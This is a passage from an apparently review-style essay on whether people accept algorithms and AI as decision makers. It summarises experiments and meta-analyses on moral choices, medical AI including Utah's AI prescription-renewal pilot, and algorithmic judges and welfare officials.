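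The fifth experiment dropped the word "executive" and had 302 participants compare the two agents directly. They used a slider to show whether a human called Everett (0) or an AI called Evalu8 (100) would lead to more ethical outcomes. The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce labour standards the company had already adopted, and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. People clearly preferred the human for making the rules but were close to evenly divided on enforcement, where the standard deviation of 38 is so large that the average can't be distinguished from the midpoint of 50.

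When asked for their reasons, 35% of those who read about enforcement mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who read about making the rules. Reasons to do with the emotion, subjectivity or complexity of moral questions were less common for enforcement (33%) than for making the rules (52%). The subjectivity of the task may therefore explain some of the difference between the two jobs. Enforcing rules can mean settling a question of fact, such as whether a supplier locks up its workers, but making them involves deciding how strict a company should be with a doubtful supplier, which depends partly on values.

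### Who should divide the money?

Dividing money fairly is a highly subjective task, but people don't necessarily want a human to do it. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment with 212 people, nearly all students. Most earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. They were then paired, and each chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. The human was a stranger who received a flat payment and was told to be fair.

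The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people surveyed about what division they considered fair. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other had none, 76% of these people left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same 76% of the time. Participants learned only that it applied patterns from a survey of several hundred people.

Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. To test whether they were avoiding human bias, Chugunova and Luhan had everyone pick a favourite painting at the start and, in one version, revealed these choices to everyone involved. Even trivial groupings like this can lead people to favour their own side. Yet participants who could hope for favouritism from the human chose the algorithm 63% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had reason to fear it. If people had wanted an impartial machine, the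 second figure should have been much higher. The threat of bias was mild, though, and the human gained nothing by being unfair.

When participants later rated each decision on 7-point scales, they considered human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer and more satisfying, even after the researchers accounted for how many tokens people won or lost. Following a recognisable principle, such as equal shares or reward for effort, mattered much more. Participants rated divisions that followed no such principle about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. The algorithm made these divisions more often (13% compared with 3% for humans) because it drew its answer separately for each type of token.

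The students' choice may also have had little to do with machines. They chose between one stranger's opinion and, in effect, the pooled opinions of several hundred people, and many might have preferred the pooled opinions even without a computer. Chugunova and Luhan found that people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which is some evidence against this explanation. The stakes were also low, with average earnings of €8.72.

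The preference extends beyond students sharing small sums. According to *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of representative scenarios. Cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their answers. In most of the experiments on moral decisions, participants learn nothing about cost or speed, two of a machine's main attractions.

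### Less outrage is not approval

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found across eight studies that people react less strongly when an algorithm rather than a person discriminates against women in hiring. A natural explanation is that the algorithm has no selfish or hostile motives, since much of people's anger at a sexist manager is about the manager's prejudice. This may also explain why people aren't similarly lenient toward self-driving cars after a crash. They don't assume that a human driver who crashes meant to, so the car's lack of motives gives them no reason to blame it less than they would a person.

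Someone might feel no anger at a hiring program and still want a person to read the applications, perhaps because it is so hard to be angry with a program. A company could also escape criticism by discriminating through software, and that is not a reason to welcome the software.

### One framework for 163 studies

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors tried to reconcile findings like these in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025). Under their Capability–Personalization Framework, people prefer AI if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not need a personal approach. Otherwise, they prefer a human. For example, a patient might accept that a program diagnoses better than a doctor but fear that it will overlook what is unique about them.

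The researchers tested this with a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and combines them. MIT Sloan (2025) reports a total of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. For each decision context, coders rated how capable AI seems compared with humans and how much the task needs personalisation. The researchers used these ratings to sort the results into four groups. The averages below are values of Cohen's d from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and leave out eight extreme results. Positive values indicate a preference for AI.

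| | Personal approach unnecessary | Personal approach necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

As the framework predicts, there was a small preference for AI in one group and a moderate preference for humans in the other three. In the main analysis, the average was −0.50 when either condition failed. Weighting the four averages in the table by number of samples gives an overall effect of about −0.2, a slight preference for humans.

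Individual studies vary a lot around these averages. Even when both conditions hold, four out of five similar studies should have results between −0.14 and 0.67 (the 80% prediction interval), so some should still find that people prefer humans.

The supplement also reports a result that the other explanations can't easily account for. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts for how much emotion and how much logical reasoning they involve. When AI seemed less capable, the average was −0.50 for emotional tasks and −0.53 for unemotional ones. When it seemed more capable, the averages were 0.18 and 0.07. The averages depended heavily on perceived capability and hardly at all on emotion. If people rejected machines mainly because machines can't feel, the averages for emotional tasks should have been much lower.

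But the framework may succeed partly because of how it defines capability. Whether AI seems better than humans at a task is close to whether people would want AI to do it, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. The ratings also came from coders, not from the people whose preferences they explain, so participants in the same study get the same scores whether they fear the algorithm or trust it.

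The researchers tested many other influences, including the type of sample, whether a study measured attitudes or behaviour, and whether participants saw both options. The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for disembodied algorithms. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, perhaps because people who worry less about their jobs find it easier to accept a machine, but this is only a guess because countries differ in many other ways.

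The meta-analysis appeared in 2025, but its articles date from 2000 to 2022, before chatbots were widely used. They cover hotel robots, computer-written news and job interviews, as well as the moral decisions that Bigman and Gray studied. The framework doesn't include morality as a separate factor. In it, parole is one more task in which AI may seem less capable and a personal approach more necessary.

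### Where the meta-analyses disagree

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found almost the same average preference for humans (d = −0.21), but they argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often "an artifact of how researchers study it". They found that this resistance varies with the label a study gives the AI, such as "robot" or "algorithm". If they are right, some of the variation that Qin and co-authors attribute to capability and personalisation may come from researchers' wording and methods.

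The two meta-analyses also seem to conflict on robots. Qin and co-authors found more appreciation for AI with a physical body. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an account of the work by Zehnle and colleagues, reports that people trust AI that feels like a helpful assistant but not AI that "seems awkwardly human". Both could be true, since a robot can have a body without looking human. Still, these findings would be of little help to a hospital deciding whether to give HealthComp a face.

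Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, drew on 287 effects from more than 119,000 people. Like Qin and co-authors, they found that capability matters, but they also list the AI's role, the scope of its expertise and how human it seems. Their central distinction is between AI as a tool and AI as an agent that acts with some independence. The Capability–Personalization Framework has no condition for this distinction. Yet most people who wanted a doctor to hear HealthComp's advice did not want HealthComp to decide, even though the patient and the operation were the same.

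### Which explanation fits which result?

People's belief that machines weigh only consequences best explains why they object more as their moral conviction rises. It explains less well why a large majority chose HealthComp over Dr. Jones when HealthComp had the better success rate, since those people were apparently happy to go by consequences. The Capability–Personalization Framework explains this choice only in part. HealthComp was more capable, but most people would probably say that a child's operation needs a personal approach, in which case the framework predicts they would choose the doctor.

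Several explanations predict that people will accept AI more readily when it enforces rules than when it writes them. An agreed rule leaves less to weigh up, makes the task more objective and favours whoever is least tempted to break it. The experiment with Evalu8 and Everett therefore can't show which explanation is right. The explanation that machines have no selfish motives comes closest to predicting that students would let an algorithm divide their money, but if it were right, the threat of favouritism should have mattered. The explanation that machines lack minds predicts both the objection to machines that decide and the milder outrage at machines that discriminate, since something that cannot think or feel cannot be sexist on purpose, but it does not predict that people would ever prefer a machine.

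People may also care about things these explanations leave out, such as accountability. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, including letting it determine criminal sentences. Risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together predicted very accurately which ones people found acceptable. The survey didn't cover humans doing the same jobs, so it can't show when people would prefer a human. But concern for accountability could explain why someone would reject a machine they consider capable, impartial and well behaved.

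Some findings fit none of the explanations. Chugunova and Luhan's participants mostly chose the algorithm but then rated human decisions as slightly fairer, and getting the decision maker they had chosen made no difference to their ratings. Direct comparison with a human also had mixed effects. It helped HealthComp when HealthComp had the better record, but it erased Evalu8's lead. The questions differed too, which may be the reason, but a theory about what people think of machines does not by itself explain why the format should matter.

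The results in *Thumbs Up or Down* are even harder to explain by the machine's qualities. In eleven studies, people reacted less positively to a favourable decision about themselves, such as an accepted application, when an algorithm made it than when a human did. The difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions. If people objected to algorithms because they thought them incompetent or heartless, the difference should have been at least as large for rejections. The researchers' explanation is that people find it easier to take personal credit for a favourable decision when a human made it.

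## Do patients accept medical decisions made by machines?

A patient with failing kidneys depends on three kinds of medical decision: working out what is wrong (diagnosis), choosing between options such as dialysis and a transplant (treatment), and deciding who gets the next scarce donor kidney (allocation). Diagnosis is a question of fact, but a mistake can kill, so a diagnostic program is what Bonnefon and colleagues call an implicit moral machine. Choosing a treatment means weighing risks on someone's behalf, as in the story of Jason's operation. Allocation means helping one patient and turning another away. Only treatment and allocation are plainly moral decisions, yet most experiments on patients' attitudes concern diagnosis or general medical advice.

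People who accept a machine for diagnosis may not accept it for treatment. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) cites two surveys from 2020. In one, 41% of patients would accept AI on its own for skin cancer screening, and 94% would accept it as an assistant. In the other, 17.7% of respondents would accept fully automated neurosurgery, and 47.7% would accept neurosurgery in which AI only assisted. The surveys differed in their respondents and questions, so the kind of decision may explain only part of the gap between them.

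### The fear of being treated as an average patient

The best-known experiments predate the spread of chatbots. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered people a free stress diagnosis. Everyone read the same accuracy figures, but 40% signed up when a human clinician would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, according to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026). Signing up is closer to real behaviour than a permissibility rating, although the stakes of a stress diagnosis are low.

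A conjoint experiment in the same series varied the type of provider, its accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and its price ($20, $40 or $60). Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, report average utilities, or scores for how much each feature attracts or repels people, of −29.78 for a machine provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. They conclude that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and a wider range might have reversed the order. Participants also differed widely in their response to the machine, with a standard deviation of 52.23. If the utilities followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the machine, other things being equal.

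Longoni and colleagues attribute the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook how one's own body and circumstances differ from other people's. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more. The researchers report that the resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

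The result for other patients limits what uniqueness neglect can explain. If people minded only when a machine might overlook what is unique about them, they would not have objected to HealthComp deciding whether to operate on Jason, a stranger's child. Uniqueness neglect better explains why people avoid a machine for their own diagnosis than why they think it wrong for a machine to make life-and-death decisions about anyone.

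Researchers have disputed how strong the reluctance is. In three of the 2019 experiments, people compared a human provider with either another human or a machine, for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. They answered on a 7-point scale on which 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that people on average preferred the machine when it was better than the human. Ratings in the three experiments averaged 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25 when the machine was slightly better, and 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48 when it was much better.

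Longoni and colleagues had instead compared these ratings with those for choosing a better human over a worse one, which were higher. In their 2020 reply, they wrote that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, and that a large enough lead in performance can outweigh the reluctance. They also described people as less sensitive to performance when the provider is a machine. If that were true, better performance should have raised the machine's ratings by less than the human's, but the experiments found no such interaction. The results look more like a fixed reduction in ratings when the provider is a machine.

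### Do patients understand their doctors?

People also find it hard to understand how medical algorithms reach their conclusions. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) agree that this puts people off, but they found that people are also put off because they overestimate how well they understand how human doctors decide. A patient whose doctor glances at a mole and calls it harmless may feel that they understand the reasoning without being able to explain it.

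Uniqueness neglect may involve a similar mistake. Bonnefon and colleagues note that patients who fear a machine will overlook their circumstances do not ask how well human doctors consider those circumstances. In both cases, people may be comparing the machine with an idealised doctor.

A patient who doesn't understand a doctor's reasoning can still ask questions, and complain if something goes wrong. *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, an article on this research, adds that people feel they can't hold AI accountable for mistakes in the same way. That concern would remain even if everyone realised how little they understood their doctors' reasoning.

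### Does adding a doctor restore trust?

Experiments since the spread of chatbots give less reason to hope that hospitals can win patients' acceptance simply by keeping AI in a supporting role. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same four exchanges, in which someone asks about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and gets an answer. ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had edited it, but participants read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or both together.

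In the first of two experiments, people rated advice labeled as a doctor's as more reliable than advice labeled as an AI's (d = 0.28) or as coming from a doctor and an AI together (d = 0.29). Both effects are small. The AI's advice and the joint advice scored about the same on reliability and empathy, so adding a doctor did not detectably help. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if the label mentioned an AI, with or without a doctor. Uniqueness neglect does not easily explain this, because participants were judging answers to other people's questions.

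Participants in the second experiment could also save a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who thought doctors wrote the answers, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% of those who thought an AI did and 22.9% of those who thought both did. These differences could easily be due to chance. Saving a link doesn't commit people to anything, so they may do it out of curiosity about a service whose advice they would hesitate to follow.

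Chen and Cui tested how people respond to a human doctor who uses AI. In June 2024, 1,762 Americans read about Doctor M, who had average experience and expertise in treating their symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 1, their intention to seek the doctor's help averaged 0.63 when Doctor M did not use AI and 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI. It fell to 0.34 for moderate use of AI and 0.30 for extensive use. The description gave ChatGPT as an example of AI and didn't explain why the doctor used it, so readers may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into an ordinary chatbot.

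Distrust of a machine's medical judgement can't fully explain patients' reluctance, because people are also less willing to see a doctor who uses AI only for paperwork. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), willingness to make an appointment among 1,276 US adults averaged 3.61 when the doctor's description did not mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used AI for administrative work, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for therapy. The differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. Perhaps any mention of AI makes people expect a less attentive doctor.

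Patients who compare the options directly are much keener on combining doctors with AI. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025), a review, found that most preferred doctors who use AI. In one of the studies it covers, 83.4% of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over a doctor alone or AI alone. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) found that 62.0% of 12,652 patients were positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. In a direct comparison, AI looks like an addition to the doctor's judgement, but readers who saw only the description of Doctor M using AI may have taken it as a substitute.

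In the largest recent conjoint experiment, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Participants chose between pairs of visits that differed in several features, such as a doctor's involvement. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability of choosing a visit, on average, in percentage points.

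| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
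| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 |

The AI's performance seems to matter more than having a clinician, partly because the comparison starts from an AI worse than a general practitioner, which hardly anyone would want. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than having a clinician does. Every visit involved AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have preferred a doctor without it. Participants also weren't told that the clinician would make the decision.

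People can find AI more acceptable when a doctor is involved than when it works alone, at least when they see both options, but they can still find a doctor less acceptable when the doctor uses AI. They seem to react mainly to being told that AI is involved. According to DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), 300 people who did not know who had written medical advice rated AI answers above doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong.

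The AI label puts some people off more than others. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) told 1,502 US adults that advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice the most credible, but whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much, and sometimes more. People more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent.

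### Who should get the kidney?

There is less evidence on allocation, but one study records people's reasons in detail. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans in 2024. Each imagined helping a hospital committee set its rules for allocating kidneys, made three choices, each between two patients, and then discussed whether AI could help professionals with such decisions.

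The participants found some of the choices hard and disagreed about them. Four changed their minds about what should count. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Some who were parents worried that this made them favour patients with children, and imagined that an AI would be more objective.

Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful and 17 wanted caution and considerable human oversight, so at least 10 held both views. One hoped that AI would keep human bias out of the decision but still wanted a human to have the final say. Some liked a machine's detachment, while others feared mistakes, bias against marginalised groups or a loss of empathy. Another participant called the loss of the human element "the scariest" prospect.

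Several participants would let AI sort patients by criteria fixed in advance or apply a strategy that human experts had chosen. Similarly, people accepted Evalu8 more readily for enforcing labour standards than for writing them. Humans would still have to decide how to prioritise patients, which is the hardest part, since the participants couldn't agree on whether a patient's children or criminal record should count.

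One participant wanted the computer to "do the cold math" so they could follow its answer without feeling guilty. The same person also recommended human oversight, but a committee member who follows the computer to avoid feeling responsible is in the loop without providing much oversight.

We can't estimate from the interviews how many people would let AI allocate kidneys alone, because the sample was tiny and the question was about AI assisting professionals. The hope of escaping human bias also appears elsewhere. Bonnefon and colleagues describe growing evidence that the groups who feel most at risk from biased human decisions may be the least averse to letting machines decide.

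### Prescription renewals in Utah

Few patients have had the chance to choose a machine that acts without a clinician approving each case. One example in diagnosis, mentioned by Bracic and colleagues, is an AI tool with FDA clearance to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on its own, with a technician operating it. For treatment, the closest example is in Utah, where since January 2026 residents have been able to ask an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. US law normally limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but the state can waive laws for promising AI products, as Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* (2026) bars the chatbot from starting new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled drugs.

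Utah plans to withdraw the doctors gradually. In the first phase a doctor must authorise every renewal, in the second the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (2026) reported after seven months that the pilot was still in the first phase, so patients had until then been using an AI with a human in the loop. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reported that by October Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on.

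In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations overall. In about 2 of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor accepted. If the company checked only 10% of cases and the system didn't improve, most of these renewals would go through without a doctor seeing them. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and automation bias could have raised their rate of agreement. The state has begun an independent review.

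Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people returning almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. This suggests the people who tried the service liked it, but it doesn't show how many others heard about it and went to their doctor instead. A renewal also continues a treatment a human has already chosen, so it is a much less serious decision than whether to operate on Jason.

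Doctors have been warier. In spring 2026, members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme, which they had learned of only after its launch. The state kept it going and set up a joint working group with the board. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* (2026) reports that patients must know they are dealing with an AI. Once the second phase begins, Utah could learn much more about acceptance by telling patients that a doctor will probably not see their request and counting how many go ahead.

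## Do people accept algorithms as judges and officials?

Patients mostly want treatment that works, but defendants who ask for bail also expect the court to listen before it decides, and may feel wronged if it doesn't, even when the decision is correct. Psychologists have studied this expectation since the 1970s under the name "procedural fairness". People tend to find a procedure fair if they can tell their side, the decision maker is neutral and respectful, and they learn the reasons for the decision.

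In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) review why being heard matters. A defendant may know something that would change the outcome, for example that his family depends on his wages. People can also find a procedure fairer when it lets them speak, even if their words have little influence, because the chance to speak treats them as members of the community whose views count. A hearing that seems a sham does not have this effect.

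This gives people a reason to object to a machine judge however accurate it is. Suppose a program could predict perfectly which defendants would flee before trial. A defendant it kept in jail could not dispute the prediction, but he could still complain that nobody had listened to him. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought courts are distinctive because the parties take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On that view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons isn't judging.

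However, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested in 1977 that law might seem more impartial if computers took over much of the work of judges, because the public suspects judges of prejudice. It is therefore hard to predict whether people will find a human or a machine judge fairer. This matters because people who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept its decision and obey the law.

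### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen and colleagues ran two vignette experiments with Americans, both before the spread of chatbots. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people read about a decision against a man who was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent.

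Some participants read that John had a hearing. If the judge was an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Some also read that the reasoning followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered, while others read that nobody could describe it in simple terms. The second experiment, in March 2021, repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The table shows how much each change moved the average fairness rating on a 7-point scale.

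| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Intelligible decision instead of unintelligible | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People did not treat a hearing before a computer as meaningless. But a hearing and an intelligible decision also made the human judge seem fairer, by about as much, so they do not narrow the gap if both judges offer them. In the second experiment the gap was 0.52 points without a hearing and 0.65 with one, a difference small enough to be chance. It closes only if the algorithm offers both improvements and the human offers neither:

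0.287 + 0.295 = 0.582, against a gap of 0.578

Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It is useful if human judges have no time for hearings and a computer can provide them cheaply. A court that can give everyone a proper hearing before a human would still seem fairer if it did. Chen and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the method by holding long hearings that never change the outcome or by giving soothing but false explanations.

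The gap is modest, with a Cohen's d of about 0.33 in the second experiment, compared with 1.6 when Bigman and Gray asked about parole. One likely reason is that Bigman and Gray did not say how competent CompNet was, whereas this algorithm was described as very good at its job. The questions also differed, since Bigman and Gray asked about permissibility and this experiment asked about fairness.

It is less clear whether the gap depends on the stakes. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. Chen and colleagues treat these as the same because the differences were not statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The sentencing gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 points smaller than the camera gap to 0.65 points larger.

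Other research suggests that the type of case does matter. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) reports two vignette experiments on divorce cases, in which people trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one. Trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complicated, rather than technically complicated or simple. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Qin and co-authors, in which the emotional content of a task hardly affected people's preferences. Perhaps emotion matters more in court because people in an emotional dispute have more they want someone to hear.

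### Is the objection really about accuracy?

Participants in the second bail experiment also rated the judge's accuracy and thoroughness, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. In a mediation analysis, accuracy accounted for 29% of the fairness gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and feeling able to make his case for only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap could shrink or even reverse where algorithms can be shown to perform better.

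That may be too hopeful. Participants had already read that the algorithm predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy", and many evidently didn't believe it or thought the human was even better. The effect could also run the other way, as in the mediation analysis of mind perception. Even if we accept all four estimates, roughly 30% of the gap remains.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, found even less support for the idea that people object to algorithms because they think them less accurate. Their 1,598 American participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, thought an algorithm deciding alone was about as accurate as a human deciding alone (4.83 against 4.90 out of 7). They still rated the algorithm as less fair, and adjusting for their accuracy ratings barely changed the difference. So at least some people object to the procedure even when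 they have no particular complaint about the results.

### Does adding an official close the gap?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach were mainly interested in decisions made partly by a human and partly by a machine. They described three public decisions. In the first, the police predict where violent assaults will happen and may then search everyone in a small area. In the second, a school board estimates which applicants will graduate. In the third, an immigration officer decides where to send refugees based on their chances of finding work.

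Each participant read all three stories with the same division of labour, which was one of four. In the first, a human analysed the case and decided. In the second, the official analysed every case, also had an algorithm's assessment, and made the decision. In the third, the official still decided, but usually relied on the algorithm's assessment and only sometimes analysed the case. In the fourth, an algorithm analysed the case and decided, and no official could override it. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome.

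| | Human alone | Algorithm, and human always checks | Algorithm, and human sometimes checks | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee matching | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Combining an algorithm with a human official closes the gap. When the official always did a separate analysis, people found the procedure fairer overall than a human working alone, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. But this saves no work, since the official still does the full analysis. When the official made only occasional checks, which does save work, people rated the procedure about as fair as a human alone. The exception was school admissions, where people clearly preferred the unaided board. A board may also inspire more confidence than a single officer,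 which would make the school case hard to compare with the other two.

Even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of 4 in every story, and on average only a quarter of a point below the human. However, 63% of the participants were men and nearly four in five had at least a four-year college degree, both higher shares than among Americans generally. Men and more educated participants gave higher fairness ratings, so the general public may be less approving.

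Both research teams then collaborated on *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants again saw the algorithm alone as less fair than the human, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

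Results from medicine were less encouraging. In experiments by Reis and colleagues, advice from a doctor and an AI together scored no better than advice from an AI alone. One difference is that those participants rated how reliable and empathetic the advice was, whereas the participants discussed above assessed a procedure. A judge who keeps the final say may satisfy people's idea of a proper procedure without improving the decision.

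The researchers warn that this could lead to "human-washing". If a judge's glance reassures people about as much as a thorough review, a court could make a bad algorithm look legitimate by having a judge sign its rulings, even if the judge signs forty an hour without reading the files. Public acceptance wouldn't show whether either kind of review catches the algorithm's mistakes.

### Algorithms in real courts

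Courts mostly use algorithms to advise judges, which is also the arrangement people find acceptable. In the United States, judges consider risk scores when they decide on bail and sentencing. China has introduced systems that recommend precedents and help judges formulate their decisions. The Nation (2026) reports that Argentina is automating various court processes and using ChatGPT to draft rulings.

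Estonia is the usual example of a country that has gone further, but its justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing a robot judge. That casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' statement the same year that Estonia was building a system to decide claims under €7,000, and on The Nation's description of AI judges as already handling small claims there.

Chatbots could make a hearing before a machine more convincing than the one in the 2020 vignettes, where the computer only transcribed what John Smith said. A chatbot could ask him questions, respond to his arguments and write out its reasons. People might then feel heard, but the fluent reasons they received might have little to do with how the system reached its decision. Chen and colleagues feared this kind of false explanation.

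People in different countries may also want different things from a court. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare the use of AI by courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia with its use in China. They argue that shared terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" have very different interpretations. The fairness experiments described here all used American participants, so their results may not carry over to Chinese courts, where judges already work with AI.

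### Who prefers the machine?

Distrust of the human is the most obvious reason to prefer a machine. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing story, the officer alone scored no higher than the algorithm alone because people thought less of the human there than in the other stories, not because they liked the algorithm better. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had damaged trust in officers.

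In a 2021 experiment on traffic policing by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. Students in a 2020 survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In both cases, people could easily suspect the human decision makers of favouritism.

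The 2026 court experiments had similar results. According to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar announcement in the Dutch law journal NJB, Black participants also found the robot court less fair than the human one, but the gap was much smaller than among White participants. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely for White participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. People who expect little fairness from human judges may be less reassured by a human reviewer.

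*Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) tested more directly whether people turn to machines when officials do not resemble them. In a conjoint experiment in October 2020, 970 Americans imagined applying for social welfare and chose who would review their application. Each choice was between two reviewers, who could be algorithms or officials of different races and genders, with more or less training.

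Participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer who was a human official rather than an algorithm. Five to six years of training, compared with less than one, raised a reviewer's chance of being chosen by about 30 points. This was true for algorithms too, although the experiment didn't define five years of training for an algorithm. Participants also thought officials were more likely than algorithms to apply equity, but saw no clear difference in how consistently the two would apply the rules.

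Black participants preferred Black officials to other officials by more than 10 points, and they preferred Black officials to the algorithm. They had no clear preference between the algorithm and an official of another race, although the researchers had expected them to favour the algorithm. This comparison had few observations, so the study could have missed a moderate preference in either direction. Women preferred female officials to male ones, but the official's gender made no difference to them when the alternative was an algorithm.

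A lack of trust in officials can therefore weaken people's preference for a human without making them prefer the machine. The stakes were also low, because the reviewer only checked whether the applicant was eligible and had completed the form. People might react differently if the reviewer could accuse them of fraud.

### What welfare claimants want

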